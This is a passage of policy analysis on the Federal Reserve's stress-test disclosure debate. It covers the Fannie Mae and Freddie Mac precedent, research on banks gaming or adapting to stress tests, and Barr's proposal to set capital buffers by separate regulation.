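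Bowman and Barr disagree about the extra capital that banks hold when they can't predict their stress test results. Barr sees it as protection in a crisis, while the Fed, in its case for disclosure, treats it partly as lost lending. Settling the disagreement requires estimates of how much the protection and the lost lending are worth, which the theory doesn't provide.

### The published test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

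An earlier regulator published the rules of its stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy and guarantee a large share of US mortgages. The government took control of both in September 2008. Barr cites this case to warn that a test can become formulaic and miss growing risks.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Frame, Gerardi and Willen found two main causes of the test's failure. The regulator left the model's structure and coefficients unchanged for as long as the rule was in force, and its scenario for house prices wasn't severe enough. Each caused the test to underestimate mortgage losses and the capital the companies needed.

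Both causes are model error, and both could have occurred without the companies exploiting the test. A secret model would also have underestimated the losses if it had stayed unchanged and used the same mild scenario. The case therefore supports Barr's warning about frozen models more directly than his warning about gaming. A published formula that stays the same for years gives companies plenty of time to find risks for which it requires too little capital, but the two causes can explain much of the failure without such exploitation.

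The Fed's new process is less rigid. The Fed can change the models every year, and it doesn't have to seek comment before making changes below the materiality thresholds. Whether the models freeze will depend on how often the Fed is willing to go through the process for larger changes and whether it has the staff to do so, which Barr doubts.

### How banks have responded

Barr gives the most direct example of exploitation. In the late 2010s some banks bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. They reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, but in a real downturn the banks would have had to keep replacing them at rapidly rising prices.

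The flaw probably relates to the test's simplifying assumption that a bank's balance sheet stays unchanged for all nine quarters, which can make a short-term hedge appear to give lasting protection. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. Barr doesn't name the banks or give detailed figures, but if his account is right, banks could find this exploit without the full equations because it was enough to know that the scenario would be a deep recession.

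Cornett, Minnick and colleagues found signs of another kind of gaming in *An Examination of Bank Behavior Around Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2020). Tested banks had higher capital ratios than other banks in the quarter when a test began, but the difference reversed in later quarters. This pattern suggests that banks took advantage of the test's timing, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly on the test rollers. It doesn't show that the banks knew of or used errors in the models.

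Other research shows only that the results are predictable. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala (2016) found that projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated for banks that took part in both. A bank could therefore estimate its projected losses fairly well from the previous year's result. But the same correlation would appear if the banks' real risks had barely changed, so it isn't evidence of exploitation.

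Banks also changed their lending. *Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests* (Acharya, Berger and Roman, 2018) found that tested banks supplied less credit, especially to riskier borrowers. *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues, 2020) found that the banks most affected by the tests moved small-business lending away from riskier markets. If those loans were riskier, the shift is what stress tests are meant to achieve. It would be exploitation only if banks had moved into loans whose risk the models underestimated.

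These studies can't show how much exploitation full disclosure adds, because they all cover years before the Fed published the equations. The Fed could now look for it directly, because the largest banks also run the scenarios through their own models and the Fed can see where its projected losses are lower than theirs. If banks expand mainly in those areas after 2025, Barr's prediction will look much stronger. But if they replace their own models with copies of the Fed's, the Fed will no longer be able to identify those areas this way.

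### Separating the test from the requirement

Barr proposes keeping the stress test but having the Fed set buffers by ordinary regulation instead of automatically from the test results. Most banks outside the group of largest, most interconnected ones would keep the current floor of 2.5%. Large banks that do a lot of trading would need a bigger buffer, perhaps through a requirement linked to the risks in their trading books. If the stress tests regularly showed that these buffers were too high or too low, the Fed would revise the regulation after public comment.

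The stress test would then be a tool for supervisors. The Fed could run several scenarios, change the models quickly and keep the details secret, while still publishing each bank's result. Barr argues that this would remove the legal reason for publishing the models. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, also wants the test to become a flexible supervisory tool (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, 2026).

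Barr acknowledges that general rules would fit each bank's particular risks less closely than an individual test does. To make up for some of this, he would let the Fed set individual requirements in exceptional cases.

Banks could also exploit the new rules by moving into assets for which the fixed, public formula requires too little capital, just as they could with a published stress test. The advantage is that the Fed would have a second measurement that banks couldn't easily calculate and had less reason to optimize against. They would still have some reason, since investors would see the results and the Fed would use them to revise the formula.

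The Fed chose to keep the link and disclose the models. After the Fed finalized the rules, the trade groups told a federal court in Ohio that they were dropping their lawsuit (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).
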